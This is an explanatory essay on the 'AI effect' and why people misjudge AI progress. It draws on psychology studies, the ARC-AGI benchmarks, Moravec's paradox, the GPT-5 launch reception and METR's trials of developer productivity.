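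Pamela McCorduck described the same habit in *Machines Who Think*, her 1979 history of the field. Whenever a computer did something new, such as play good checkers, a "chorus of critics" replied that it wasn't thinking. She later added that other fields absorbed AI's practical successes, which left AI researchers with only the unsolved problems.

The best-known version of this idea has two wordings. Douglas Hofstadter's 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* credited the computer scientist Larry Tesler with "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet". Tesler later said that he had actually said "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet", the wording Garry Kasparov quoted in 2017. Hofstadter's wording is about the name of a research field, while Tesler's is about people who define humanity by its intelligence and so must find another name for anything a machine manages to do.

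Many books attribute the line "As soon as it works, no one calls it AI anymore" to John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence". The earliest attribution O'Toole found is by the computer scientist Bertrand Meyer in October 2011, just after McCarthy's death. Three popular books about AI that repeat the line all cite the same 2012 article. McCarthy may well have said it, but an anonymous version, "If it works, it isn't AI", was circulating by 1984.

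Versions of this idea differ on when a program stops being called AI. In some it has to work, in others it has to be useful, and in others people have to understand it. Chatbots are a good test because hundreds of millions of people find them useful, but even their makers can't fully explain how they produce their answers. Nearly everyone still calls them AI. That suggests understanding matters more than usefulness, although four years may be too short to tell, and the companies selling chatbots have an incentive to keep the name.

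### Losing the label

O'Toole's example of a product that lost the AI label is software that does algebra and calculus. Building it was one of the early AI researchers' goals, and they made so much progress that computer scientists moved it to another subfield, the design and analysis of algorithms.

Some definitions of AI exclude a problem once computers outperform people at it. Elaine Rich's 1983 textbook defined AI as the study of how to make computers do things at which, at the moment, people are better. Under that definition, work on chess programs stopped being AI research in 1997, even if nobody's opinion of it changed.

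The AI effect, though, can explain why people overlook a service only if they once thought of it as AI. Most people who use spam filters and fraud checks probably never thought of them that way.

### Replacing the test

People can also stop treating a task as a test of intelligence. According to *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (2026), people considered chess a good measure of intelligence until programs could beat masters by mechanically exploring possible moves, and then largely abandoned that view. The paper asks whether we would have to change our standards again if AI passed our current tests of understanding and creativity.

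Something similar may have happened to the Turing test. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a test in which a judge holds typed conversations with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), judges chatted with both for five minutes. When the researchers instructed OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to adopt a humanlike persona, the judges picked it as the human 73% of the time. Semafor's *AI keeps pushing intelligence boundaries* (2025) quotes a remark that this "barely made the news".

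The muted reaction doesn't show that many people changed their standard. According to Rapaport's *Has AI Succeeded?* (2026), some people think language models have passed the test and therefore show signs of thinking, some think they have passed without being intelligent, and some think they haven't passed. The second group may have believed all along that a machine could pass without being intelligent. Joseph Weizenbaum's ELIZA, a very simple program from 1966 that turned users' remarks into questions, had shown how readily people credit a machine with understanding. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra thought the question of whether machines can think was about as relevant as whether submarines can swim.

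The Turing test also changes without anyone revising it, because it relies on human judges. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* points out that people's ideas of humans and machines will shift as they get used to chatbots, so later judges may notice chatbot habits that fooled the judges of 2025.

### Revising what makes people special

Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin, two psychologists then at Stanford, used the name "AI effect" for a change in how people see themselves. They suspected that people treat AI as a rival group and stress whatever still sets humans apart from it. *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023) describes their test. They listed ten human attributes that AI seems to share, such as using logic and recognising faces, and ten that seem distinctively human, such as humour and love. Two hundred people rated humans as more capable than AI on all 20, but only slightly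 more capable on the shared ones.

The researchers then gave half of another group of about 800 people an article called "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution" and the other half a text about the remarkable features of trees. Everyone then rated how essential each attribute was to being human. Those who had read about AI gave the distinctively human attributes higher ratings than those who had read about trees did.

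Santoro and Monin had also expected readers of the AI article to downgrade the attributes humans share with machines, but they didn't. People who had just read that machines were good at logic still thought logic was as essential to being human as the other group did. This is evidence against the idea that people stop seeing an ability as essential to being human once a machine acquires it.

Their paper reports five studies with a total of 5,111 participants. One study tested whether any humanlike object would produce the same result, and another tested whether participants were giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. Santoro and Monin concluded that neither explained the effect. In the last study, mentioning advances in AI was enough to produce it.

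Santoro and Monin note in a summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology that these experiments took place before ChatGPT became widely known, and they wonder whether people who now use such tools every day still feel threatened. The experiments measured participants' beliefs about humans a few minutes after reading, but didn't measure their views on how fast AI was improving. Someone could decide that love matters more to being human and still think that AI is improving quickly.

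Later studies have asked related questions without repeating the experiment. Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Our tools redefine what it means to be us*, ran three experiments with 920 participants and did find a downgrade. In the first, some people read that systems such as ChatGPT had a remarkable level of agency, meaning the capacity to think, plan and act. Others read that robots were still in their infancy, and a third group read nothing. Participants then rated whether abilities such as planning were more essential for robots (1) or for humans (7). The average rating was 4.65 among people who read about capable systems, 5.20 among those who read about primitive ones and 5.01 among those who read nothing.

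That scale makes the result hard to interpret. A lower score could mean that planning now seems less important to being human, or only that it seems more important to being a robot. Santoro and Monin asked about humans alone, which may be why they found no downgrade.

In *Large language models have divergent effects on self-perceptions of mind*, Jacobs, Pazhoohi and Kingstone (2024) questioned people before and after they saw a language model's responses. Afterwards, people thought the abilities to act and to feel were less uniquely human, but rated their own abilities higher. This doesn't contradict Santoro and Monin, because an attribute can be essential without being unique. Most people would call affection for one's children essential to being human, although other animals seem to feel it too.

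### How the effect could make progress look slow

Suppose that in 1990 people listed ten tasks that seemed to require intelligence, and machines could do none of them. By 2026 machines can do seven. If people have replaced those seven with new tasks that machines can't do, machines still score 0% on the current list, and AI seems to have made no progress in 36 years. On the original list, their score has risen from 0% to 70%.

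This happens only if people actually judge AI by what they currently call AI or intelligence. That is plausible, since most people don't keep a list of old predictions, and many think of chatbots first when they hear "AI".

They must also stop counting tasks as AI once machines can do them, and the evidence for this is more mixed. Chess is a clear case, but AlphaGo's victory is still a standard example of AI ten years later, and nearly all the researchers whom Krafft and colleagues surveyed called Siri AI. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* reports a friend's guess that most people in 1995 would have considered today's AI humanlike. He may be right, but his guess can't be checked, and many of those people might have changed their minds after using a chatbot for a week.

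Finally, the argument depends on people forgetting the tasks they crossed off, or at least leaving them out when they judge how far AI has come. This is its weakest part, because someone can decide that chess doesn't require intelligence and still remember that computers used to lose at it. People who keep having to replace their tests may even conclude that AI is moving unusually fast, particularly if tests that used to last decades now last months.

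The argument therefore works best for people who follow AI only occasionally, because they see its current failures but have no list of earlier ones to compare them with.

### When dropping a test is the right response

The argument also assumes that people are making a mistake when they drop a test, but they may have learned something about the task. Passing a test is good evidence of broad intelligence only if a machine without broad intelligence would probably fail it, and people sometimes discover that such a machine can pass.

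Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that a chess machine has broad intelligence. She believes that a machine with broad intelligence would beat the champion 90% of the time, and one without it 5% of the time. If the machine wins, she should raise her 10% to about 67%, which is 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.045). Then she learns how the program works and realises that a narrow machine with enough computing power would also win 90% of the time. The win is no longer evidence of broad intelligence, so she is right to move the goalposts and go back to 10%.

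In *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, the book that made Tesler's line famous, Hofstadter predicted that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence and wouldn't be merely a chess player. In 1996, after Deep Blue had won a game against Kasparov, he told the New York Times, "My God, I used to think chess required thought". He concluded that a machine could play chess without deep thinking, even if Kasparov was a deep thinker.

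McCarthy's disappointment with Deep Blue is harder to explain by human pride alone, because he had spent four decades trying to build intelligent machines. In a 1997 review in *Science*, he compared computer chess to a version of genetics in which researchers had concentrated on breeding fruit flies for racing, which would have produced very fast flies but little science. He complained that the programmers had substituted an enormous amount of computing for an understanding of the game, not that Deep Blue was unlike a person. McCarthy (2007) defined AI as the science and engineering of making intelligent machines, and didn't require them to copy biology.

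The man famous for complaining that people disown AI's successes also disowned the most famous one, and had a good reason. *Summits and Goalposts*, an essay in a personal newsletter, uses the image of a false summit, which looks like the top of a mountain until the climber reaches it. The essay accepts that abilities once thought sufficient for "reasoning" or "creativity" no longer seem so now that language models have them, but it calls the usual charge of moving the goalposts "too quick". Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, give a reason to expect false summits. They argue that AI is likely to combine superhuman and subhuman abilities in patterns not seen in people, so success on one test is a poor guide to performance on the next.

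The trouble with this defence is that if every success proves the task was easier than it looked, no success can ever count as evidence of intelligence. Gilestro, in *The Mimicry Trap*, compares today's critics of language models with Thomas Jefferson, who dismissed the poetry of Phillis Wheatley, an enslaved African woman, as imitation without creativity. The comparison shows that the charge of mimicry can come from a prejudice that no performance would overcome. But it doesn't show that the charge is false of language models, because there was ample evidence besides her poems that Wheatley had a mind like Jefferson's.

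An objection deserves more weight if the critic made it before the machine succeeded. Hubert Dreyfus was saying in the 1960s that winning at games would prove little, so he can't have invented the point to explain away Deep Blue. An objection is also stronger if the critic can name something the machine can't do but should be able to do if it really has the ability. An amateur provided this kind of evidence by exploiting a blind spot to beat a superhuman Go program.

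### The ARC-AGI tests

The ARC-AGI benchmarks are useful for comparing these explanations because their designer expected the problem seen with chess. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, published the first version in 2019 and argued that skill alone is a poor sign of intelligence, since developers can produce it with enough practice data or computing. He wanted to measure how efficiently a system learns something new. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

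| Version | Released | Task | Early score | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | Work out a rule from a few grids | 0% (GPT-3, 2020) | 97.5% (Claude Opus 5, July 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | Harder puzzles of the same kind | Below 10% | 77.1% (Gemini 3.1 Pro, February 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Learn unfamiliar games without instructions | 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.6) | 62.7% or 99.9% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |

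From a distance, this looks like a clear case of the AI effect. Each time scores rose, the ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit that runs the tests, released a new one on which AI did badly. According to the foundation's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), that model scored 97.5% on the first version and 30.16% on the third. Anyone who saw only the results of the newest test in July 2026 would have thought AI was failing at something most people find easy.

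The case for replacing the first version was nevertheless strong. The foundation found that entries to a 2020 contest, which mostly searched blindly through combinations of simple operations, had together solved 49% of its hidden puzzles. Like chess, the test had partly rewarded a method it wasn't meant to reward. In December 2024, after OpenAI's o3 had scored 87.5% with a very large amount of computing, Chollet wrote that AI will have reached general intelligence, and replacing the test will no longer be justified, when nobody can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI.

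This rule answers the objection that no success could ever count, but how soon it is met depends partly on how hard people look for new tasks. A determined designer may find a few tasks that AI fails long after it has overtaken people at most work.

The third version also changed the scoring. It divides the number of actions a person needed by the number the system needs and squares the result, so a system that takes ten times as many actions to complete a level earns 1% for it. The 0.5% score at launch was therefore not the share of games that AI could finish.

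*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard *harness*, the software that passes information between the model and the game. In a result from the same day, Astra scored 99.9% with a second harness, which uses OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view. The foundation treats 62.7% as the figure to compare with other models, while OpenAI says that Astra "saturates" the test. The foundation also said it was not claiming Astra is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human intellectual abilities.

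OpenAI's figure fairly measures what Astra can do with the best available support, and the foundation's fairly measures how it compares with other models. Either way, the best score in March was at most 0.5%, so even 62.7% is a huge rise in under six months, whatever one thinks about general intelligence. A solved test can be poor evidence that a machine is intelligent but excellent evidence that machines are improving. The AI effect distorts perceived progress only when people dismiss the evidence of improvement along with the evidence of intelligence.

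### Old software with a new label

Since ChatGPT's launch in 2022, the trend has mostly reversed, and companies have applied the AI label to software that for years was not called AI. In his Communications of the ACM column, Haigh quotes the AI researcher Michael Wooldridge, who wrote that many machine-learning experts would be surprised and possibly irritated to hear their work called AI. Haigh thinks this was already false when Wooldridge's book came out in 2021.

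The consultancy Gartner described one form of this in 2025 as "agent washing". Sellers were renaming existing chatbots and office automation tools as AI agents without making them much more able to act on their own. Gartner estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of companies selling AI agents really had them, but it didn't publish enough detail for anyone to check the number. In 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission fined two investment firms a total of $400,000 for claiming to use AI in ways that they didn't.

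The practice is older than ChatGPT. In 2019 the investment firm MMC Ventures examined 2,830 European start-ups classified as AI companies and found no evidence that AI mattered to the products of about 40% of them. It also found that start-ups with the label tended to raise more money.

Relabelling products as AI can distort perceived progress in either direction. It makes AI seem to be spreading faster than it is, because a firm can become an "AI user" when its supplier renames a product. It can also make AI seem worse than it is, because customers who buy a renamed phone menu will blame AI when the menu can't understand them.

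The linguist Emily Bender, a prominent critic of the industry, finds all this unsurprising. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the term has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. McCarthy and his co-authors used it in their 1955 funding proposal to group a mixture of projects, so in her view it was a marketing term from the start. It now covers programs that predict protein shapes, play Go, match photographs of faces and generate text. Bender says these are separate, purpose-built systems, and that the shared name creates the illusion of a single thing that can learn to do them all. She thinks definitions of AI fail because they appeal either to human intelligence, which is itself poorly defined, or to a vague similarity to people.

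If Bender is right, AI is not a fixed category that solved problems can leave, and people use or drop the name depending on whether it sells or embarrasses them. The AI effect then needs no psychological explanation. This fits the AI winters, when many researchers preferred the name "machine learning".

Her claim that the systems are all purpose-built fits 2016 better than 2026. AlphaGo could only play Go, but one chatbot can now translate a letter, write a program and prove a theorem. Bender replies that such claims extrapolate from finite sets of test questions, which a model may answer well without reasoning. That is a reason to doubt how far the chatbot's abilities extend, but it is still one system doing many tasks.

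*What Does 'Human-Centred AI' Mean?* (2025), by another critic, proposes keeping the term "AI" but redefining it as a relationship between a technology and human thinking. A spam filter would count as AI because it takes over mental work from people, and it would still count once it worked well. The drawback is that many old tools, perhaps including the pocket calculator, might count too.

Bender's objection is strongest when "AI progress" doesn't refer to a particular system. Protein prediction improved greatly between 2016 and 2020, and chatbots did between 2022 and 2026, but averaging their progress with that of robot vacuum cleaners wouldn't produce a meaningful speed for AI as a whole.

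## Uneven ability and improvements most users do not see

A single chatbot can also improve quickly at one kind of task and hardly at all at another. *Uneven ability* means being strong at some tasks but weak at others that people find easier. Researchers often call it "jaggedness", a term from a 2023 experiment in which Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave some Boston Consulting Group consultants access to GPT-4. On product-development tasks, the consultants with GPT-4 worked faster and produced better results. On a business problem that looked about as hard, they were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than those without it.

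The consultants couldn't tell in advance which kind of task they had. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) argues that a model's usefulness therefore depends on both its average quality and whether people can find the areas where it is reliable. Similarly, two people who try the same model on different tasks can form opposite views of AI progress.

### Moravec's paradox

The best-known account of this unevenness comes from the roboticist Hans Moravec, who wrote in his 1988 book *Mind Children* that it was fairly easy to make computers match adults on intelligence tests, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's skill at perceiving and moving. For example, a chess robot finds it easier to choose a move than to pick up the piece. Erdil (2024) notes in *Moravec’s paradox and its implications* that computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s, but software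 did not match people at outlining each cat in a photograph until the 2010s.

Moravec's explanation was evolution. Animals have been improving their senses and movements for hundreds of millions of years, while abstract thought may be less than 100,000 years old. On this view, seeing feels easier than mathematics because evolution has equipped people far better for it.

Erdil thinks age alone can't be the explanation, because basic communication is also ancient and computers exchange information far faster than people do. He adds that doing the task better must also have greatly helped animals survive and reproduce. Eyesight and balance meet both conditions, but communication meets only the first, because being good at it brings little advantage when the rest of the species is bad at it.

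He also argues that evolution can't have stored the skills themselves in our genes. The human genome holds about 400 megabytes of information, while the connections in a brain may hold 100 terabytes, or 250,000 times as much. So evolution instead refined how the brain is built and how it learns.

Erdil's account also explains why people misjudge difficulty. We tend to call a task hard when some people do it much better than others. Crossing a crowded room without bumping into anybody seems easy because nearly everyone can do it, while chess seems hard because a few people are vastly better at it than the rest. In late 2024 he used this to predict that AI would automate mathematics, software engineering, novel-writing and composing music before plumbing, car repair and surgery. Two years later the predictions about mathematics and software look good, but the one about novels looks doubtful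 if critics such as TheZvi are right about AI prose.

Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, says that people who ignore the paradox fall for the fallacy that "easy things are easy and hard things are hard". Experts fall for it too. Herbert Simon thought that everything interesting in cognition took longer than 100 milliseconds, the time a person needs to recognise their mother. In 2016 Andrew Ng, a leading machine-learning researcher, said that AI could probably automate any mental task that takes a typical person less than a second, then or in the near future. When DeepMind's researchers called Go one of the most challenging domains, Gary Marcus replied that charades was much harder for a machine.

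The fallacy can lead to disappointment or surprise. People who see a computer win at chess may expect a robot to do the laundry soon, and wrongly conclude that AI has stalled when none appears. Someone who sees a chatbot miscount the letters in a word may assume that it can't do anything harder, and then be surprised when it proves a theorem.

### Is the paradox true in general?

Mitchell's examples show that the paradox doesn't reliably predict future progress. In 2021 she listed carrying on a conversation among the hardest challenges for machines, and ChatGPT appeared the following year.

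Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, reported in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (AI as Normal Technology, January 2026) that nobody had ever tested the paradox on a fair sample of tasks. Many tasks are easy for both people and machines, such as playing noughts and crosses or measuring how bright an image is, and many are hard for both, such as predicting hit songs or reading undeciphered scripts. Researchers find both kinds uninteresting, so they mostly discuss the tasks on which people and machines differ.

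Suppose there are 100 tasks, of which 40 are easy for both people and machines, 40 are hard for both, 10 are easy only for people and 10 are easy only for machines. Whether a task is hard for people then correctly predicts whether it is hard for machines in 80 of the 100 cases. But if researchers discuss only the other 20 tasks, the prediction seems to be wrong every time.

Narayanan also doubts the evolutionary explanation. The programs Moravec had in mind, such as STRIPS, which planned the actions of the robot Shakey, reasoned well only in tiny worlds with fixed rules. Reasoning about law or medicine needs common sense, which is supposed to be hard for AI. People cited computer vision as an example of the paradox until deep learning greatly improved it around 2012. The main scientific ideas behind that breakthrough already existed when Moravec published his book.

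Narayanan's point about selection is convincing, but his further claim that superhuman AI reasoning is a myth is harder to defend now that AI is proving new theorems. Mathematics does fit his alternative explanation, though, which is that machines reason best where their answers can be checked.

In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) gave 414 school mathematics problems to people and to ChatGPT 3.5, and measured each problem's difficulty by the share of people who got it wrong. ChatGPT got 82% right and the average person 67%. ChatGPT's success did not correlate with human difficulty, whereas the paradox would predict that it did better on the problems people found harder. The study covered one subject and one old model, so it can't settle the general question, but it suggests that how hard a problem is for AI may often be unrelated to how hard it is for people, rather than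 the reverse of it.

### Judging a system by one answer

Most people have not studied which questions AI gets wrong, so they guess from the answers they have seen. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, measured how people make these guesses. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgements, using questions from 79 kinds of task.

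Most randomly chosen pairs of questions didn't change anyone's mind, so the researchers trained a small language model, BERT, to find pairs that would. Its predictions suggest that people update more after mistakes, with an average chance of changing their estimate of 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. People also generalised in ways that seem sensible. A mistake in chemistry lowered their confidence about metabolism, but a correct answer about a television sitcom didn't change their confidence about arithmetic.

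Users' sensible generalisations about what a model can do fail when its abilities don't fit together as a person's would. Vafa and colleagues imagine two models that are both perfect at arithmetic. One can do nothing else, while the other can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which is simpler. A user gives the first model only arithmetic, and it gets everything right. After seeing the second model do multivariable calculus, the user trusts it with all three subjects in equal amounts, and it gets a third of the questions wrong, so the more capable model looks less reliable.

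When Vafa and colleagues compared eight models, GPT-4 matched people's expectations best if the user would rely on any answer that seemed more than 50% likely to be right. If the user required 99% confidence, GPT-4 matched them worst. The differences at that level were small (0.379 on their scale, against 0.392 for the best model), and the researchers used BERT to predict users' beliefs instead of measuring them for each model. The models are from 2023 or earlier, so the study is better evidence about people than about today's AI.

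Another experiment, in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), found that people expected an AI's abilities to be closely linked even after seeing evidence that they weren't. Dreyfuss and Raux's explanation, which they call human projection, is that people judge a machine as they would judge a person. In a person, failing an easy question is strong evidence of low ability, and passing a hard one is strong evidence of high ability.

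In one experiment, participants expected ChatGPT to do worse on problems that people found harder, but this expectation was only about half as strong as it was for a human. When they saw ChatGPT fail, they lost more confidence in it if the problem was easy for people.

Experience didn't fully correct this. Dreyfuss and Raux had 117 people make 60 choices about whether to give a problem to a human or an AI. Humans were better at one colour-coded set of problems (78% against 66%) and the AI was far better at the other (66% against 23%), so the best policy was to give each the set it was better at. When the AI had a name and a chatty manner, 34% of people ended up giving it every problem, compared with 15% when it was a nameless "black box".

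The same habit can drive users away. In a field experiment, Dreyfuss and Raux showed parents real mistakes by Dewey, a parenting chatbot most of whose answers are very useful. The mistaken answers were all equally useless, but some were more understandable by human standards than others. If a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy, for example, advice on where to install the seat is an understandable mistake, while a recommendation of baby food is bizarre. Afterwards, 49% of parents who had seen the understandable mistakes chose a link to the chatbot over a link to articles, compared with 39% of those who had seen the bizarre ones.

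A newer experiment, reported in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), didn't find this effect on what people would pay. In it, 577 Americans saw an AI tool draw ten diagrams, with one, three or five mistakes. They then bid for the chance to use the tool, and earned 50 cents each time it succeeded. The average bid fell from 27 cents after one mistake to 21 cents after five, but it was about the same whether the mistakes were on the easy diagrams (23 cents) or the hard ones (25 cents).

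The difference may come from the study design. Anthis and colleagues told participants the tool's overall error rate before the bidding, so participants did not have to infer it from a few striking failures. Their general expectations of AI did fall somewhat more after easy mistakes. Outside the laboratory, people who see a video of a chatbot failing a riddle don't learn from it how often the chatbot succeeds.

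### Why a better model can look unchanged

A simple formula shows how a large improvement can pass unnoticed. Suppose a model has a certain ability, each task has a difficulty, and

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

Exam designers use the same kind of formula to score candidates, and METR's time-horizon curve has the same shape. If ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50%. This table shows how the chance of success changes when a model's ability rises from 1 to 3.

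| Task | Difficulty | Success at ability 1 | Success at ability 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | −3 | 98.2% | 99.8% |
| Medium | 0 | 73% | 95% |
| Hard | 3 | 12% | 50% |

Someone who asks 35 easy questions a week has a 53% chance of seeing no mistakes that week with the older model, and a 92% chance with the newer one. Since many weeks were already free of mistakes with the older model, this user may not notice any change. An engineer who gives the model ten hard tasks a week will see successes rise from about one to five, and may feel that everything has changed.

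The newer model's mistakes on easy tasks fell from about 18 per thousand to 2.5. That would matter a great deal to a company that handles a million customer questions, but one person can't see it in a week of chatting.

Dreyfuss and Raux point out that a formula like this assumes the same tasks are hard for every system, which is doubtful. "Difficulty" here has to mean difficulty for the machine. If a chatbot is bad at counting letters, raising its success rate from 12% to 50% still leaves it failing for half the people who try it, and they are likely to judge it harshly because the task is so easy for them.

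### Gains in specialist work

Garrison Lovely argued in TIME in January 2025 that progress had become invisible to most people because it had moved to specialist work. Besides the test scores described earlier, Lovely cited an experiment in which METR gave the same machine-learning tasks to AI agents and human experts. The agents did better when both had two hours. With eight hours the median human did better, but the best agents still beat more than a third of the experts. Much of the gain came from better software that let the models use tools and work through several steps, so people didn't see it in an ordinary chat.

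Lovely worried that politicians and the public would ignore AI because they saw only its silly mistakes. He found that many big news sites hadn't mentioned o3 in the weeks after OpenAI announced it, and according to Obsolete, headlines the day after the announcement suggested that AI was slowing down. The press had some excuse, since OpenAI had reported o3's scores itself and journalists couldn't try the full model until its release in April 2025.

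The researcher Andrej Karpathy, a former director of AI at Tesla, updated the argument in April 2026. He described two groups of people who were talking past each other. Many people had tried a free version of ChatGPT the year before and still judged AI by it, or laughed at videos of it failing. Others paid for the newest coding agents, used them professionally, and had watched them finish programming work that would normally take days or weeks.

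Willison (2026), a programmer who quoted Karpathy's post on his blog, added the example of ChatGPT's voice mode, which ran on a much older and weaker model than the text version and gave April 2024 as its knowledge cutoff. People might reasonably assume that the AI they can talk to is the cleverest one, so they would blame AI in general for its mistakes.

According to Karpathy, paying for a better model doesn't remove the difference, because recent gains have been much larger in programming, mathematics and research than in writing or advice. He said this is partly because developers improve models by *reinforcement learning*, in which a model practices and is scored on the results, as AlphaGo was when it played against itself. This works best when a computer can assign the score, for example by running a program's tests, but no such check exists for a letter of condolence. He also said that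 companies earn more from business software than from everyday chat, so they assign more staff to it.

The first reason fits METR's finding that models do worse at tasks calling for judgement. It also explains why ease of checking can predict progress better than Moravec's paradox does. But the contrast between specialist and everyday use isn't absolute. In *2025*, a review of that year, Willison (2025) reports that the same reasoning methods had made searching the web with AI reliable enough to answer his more complicated questions, which could benefit anyone who looks things up.

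### How many people use the best models?

AI companies publish little data on how many people are in each of Karpathy's groups. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all sell subscriptions costing $200 a month or more, but Willison notes that none has said how many subscribers it has at each price.

The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that about 5% of ChatGPT's 800 million regular users paid for it. That figure is a year old, and it is an imperfect measure of how many people use the most capable AI tools. Someone on a $20 plan may never select the strongest model, and someone who uses a coding agent at work may not have their own subscription.

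OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave more direct figures in August 2025. He said that before the launch of GPT-5, fewer than 1% of free users and 7% of those on the $20 plan used a reasoning model on a given day. So seven months after Lovely's article, hardly any free users were using the models on which he had based his argument. Within days of the launch, the shares had risen to 7% and 24%. They may be much higher now, but there is no recent public figure.

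### The GPT-5 launch

OpenAI released GPT-5 to free and paying users on 7 August 2025. Altman said that using it was like talking to a PhD-level expert. Expectations were already high because people had been waiting for GPT-5 since GPT-4 came out in March 2023.

Many users were disappointed by GPT-5. OpenAI's launch presentation included charts whose bars didn't match their numbers. The company removed older models from ChatGPT, but brought GPT-4o back for paying customers within days because so many people missed its friendlier manner. Altman admitted that ChatGPT's new system for choosing between quick answers and longer reasoning had failed for part of the first day, which made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". Gary Marcus called the model "overdue, overhyped and underwhelming".

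Some of these complaints had little to do with capability. A person who misses GPT-4o's warmth hasn't found that GPT-5 is worse at mathematics.

Independent measurements showed clear but not startling progress. METR estimated GPT-5's 50% time horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, with a range of roughly one to four and a half hours. This was a modest step beyond o3, which OpenAI had released four months earlier. But as Willison reads METR's chart, the best models of 2024 managed less than 30 minutes, and GPT-4 only a few minutes. Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5 was a major leap over GPT-4 on benchmarks, as GPT-4 had been over GPT-3.

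Both findings can be true because most of the improvement had come gradually, through intermediate models such as o1 and o3. If ability in the formula above rises from 1 to 3 in four equal steps, success on the hard task goes from 12% to 18%, 27%, 38% and 50%. Someone who tries every new model never sees a jump of more than 12 points, while someone who goes straight from the first model to the last sees a jump of 38 points.

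By this reasoning, free users should have been the most impressed, because few had tried the models in between. But according to Altman's figures, only 7% of them used the reasoning version on a typical day after the launch, which means many were comparing one quick chatbot with another.

Still, the disappointed users were partly right. OpenAI had encouraged people to expect a dramatic leap, and GPT-5 wasn't one compared with o3. Lovely's 2024 prediction that the next generation of models would disappoint was right, at least about the reception.

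### Feeling faster while working more slowly

Professional programmers, Karpathy's second group, can also misjudge AI. The best evidence comes from a randomised trial by METR, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). METR recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

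The developers expected AI to cut the time their tasks took by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. In fact, the tasks took 19% longer with AI. METR also asked economists and machine-learning experts for forecasts, and both groups expected AI to cut the time by nearly 40%.

Screen recordings suggest why. With AI, the developers spent less time writing code and looking things up, and more time writing instructions, waiting for answers and checking them. Work that takes less effort may feel faster.

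The 95% confidence interval for the slowdown ran from 2% to 39%, so its size is very uncertain. The developers also knew their projects unusually well, which left AI less to add. METR (2025) considered the lesson that "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" much more robust than the claim that AI slows developers down.

METR began a larger trial with newer tools in August 2025. METR (2026) reported in February that the data were unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, even for a study. Tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI among developers from the first trial, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more, and 4% less among new recruits, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero effect.

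Missing tasks can make a speed-up look smaller than it is. Suppose AI halves the time needed for 50 tasks and makes no difference to another 50 of the same length. The true saving is 25%. If developers withhold half of the tasks that AI speeds up, because they don't want to risk doing them by hand, the study includes only 25 halved tasks and 50 unchanged ones, and the measured saving is about 17%.

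METR therefore thinks AI probably helped developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier. But Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower* quotes METR's warning that the data are "only very weak evidence" for how much. In *METR’s developer productivity research*, Bowley (2026) corrects posts that presented the follow-up as proof of an 18% productivity gain. People who cite the first trial as proof that AI slows programmers down today make a similar mistake, since the tools it tested are more than a year old.

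The trial also casts doubt on other self-reports, including the Anthropic employees' belief that AI made them about 12 times as productive. People also misjudge how often they use AI. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) compared how participants said they would like to do simple tasks with how they then did them. Almost nobody said they would use AI to think of another word for "enjoy", but 54% did. More than a fifth used it to work out which day comes two days after Monday.

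*The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) cites an experiment in which unreliable AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident.

Not all programmers like AI tools, however. Dubach's *93% of developers use AI coding tools. Productivity hasn't moved* cites a 2025 survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, in which the share with a favourable view of the tools had fallen from 70% to 60%. Two-thirds of respondents complained of answers that were "almost right but not quite". Code like that is probably slow to fix, which may partly explain the result of METR's trial.

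### What test scores leave out

Like personal impressions, test scores can be unreliable, because they can exaggerate a model's ability. SWE-bench Verified, the coding benchmark Lovely relied on, gives a model a real bug report and runs the project's own tests on the model's repair. The projects are public, so the correct repair may have been in the model's training data, as bar exam questions may have been in GPT-4's. The tests may also miss faults in the repair.

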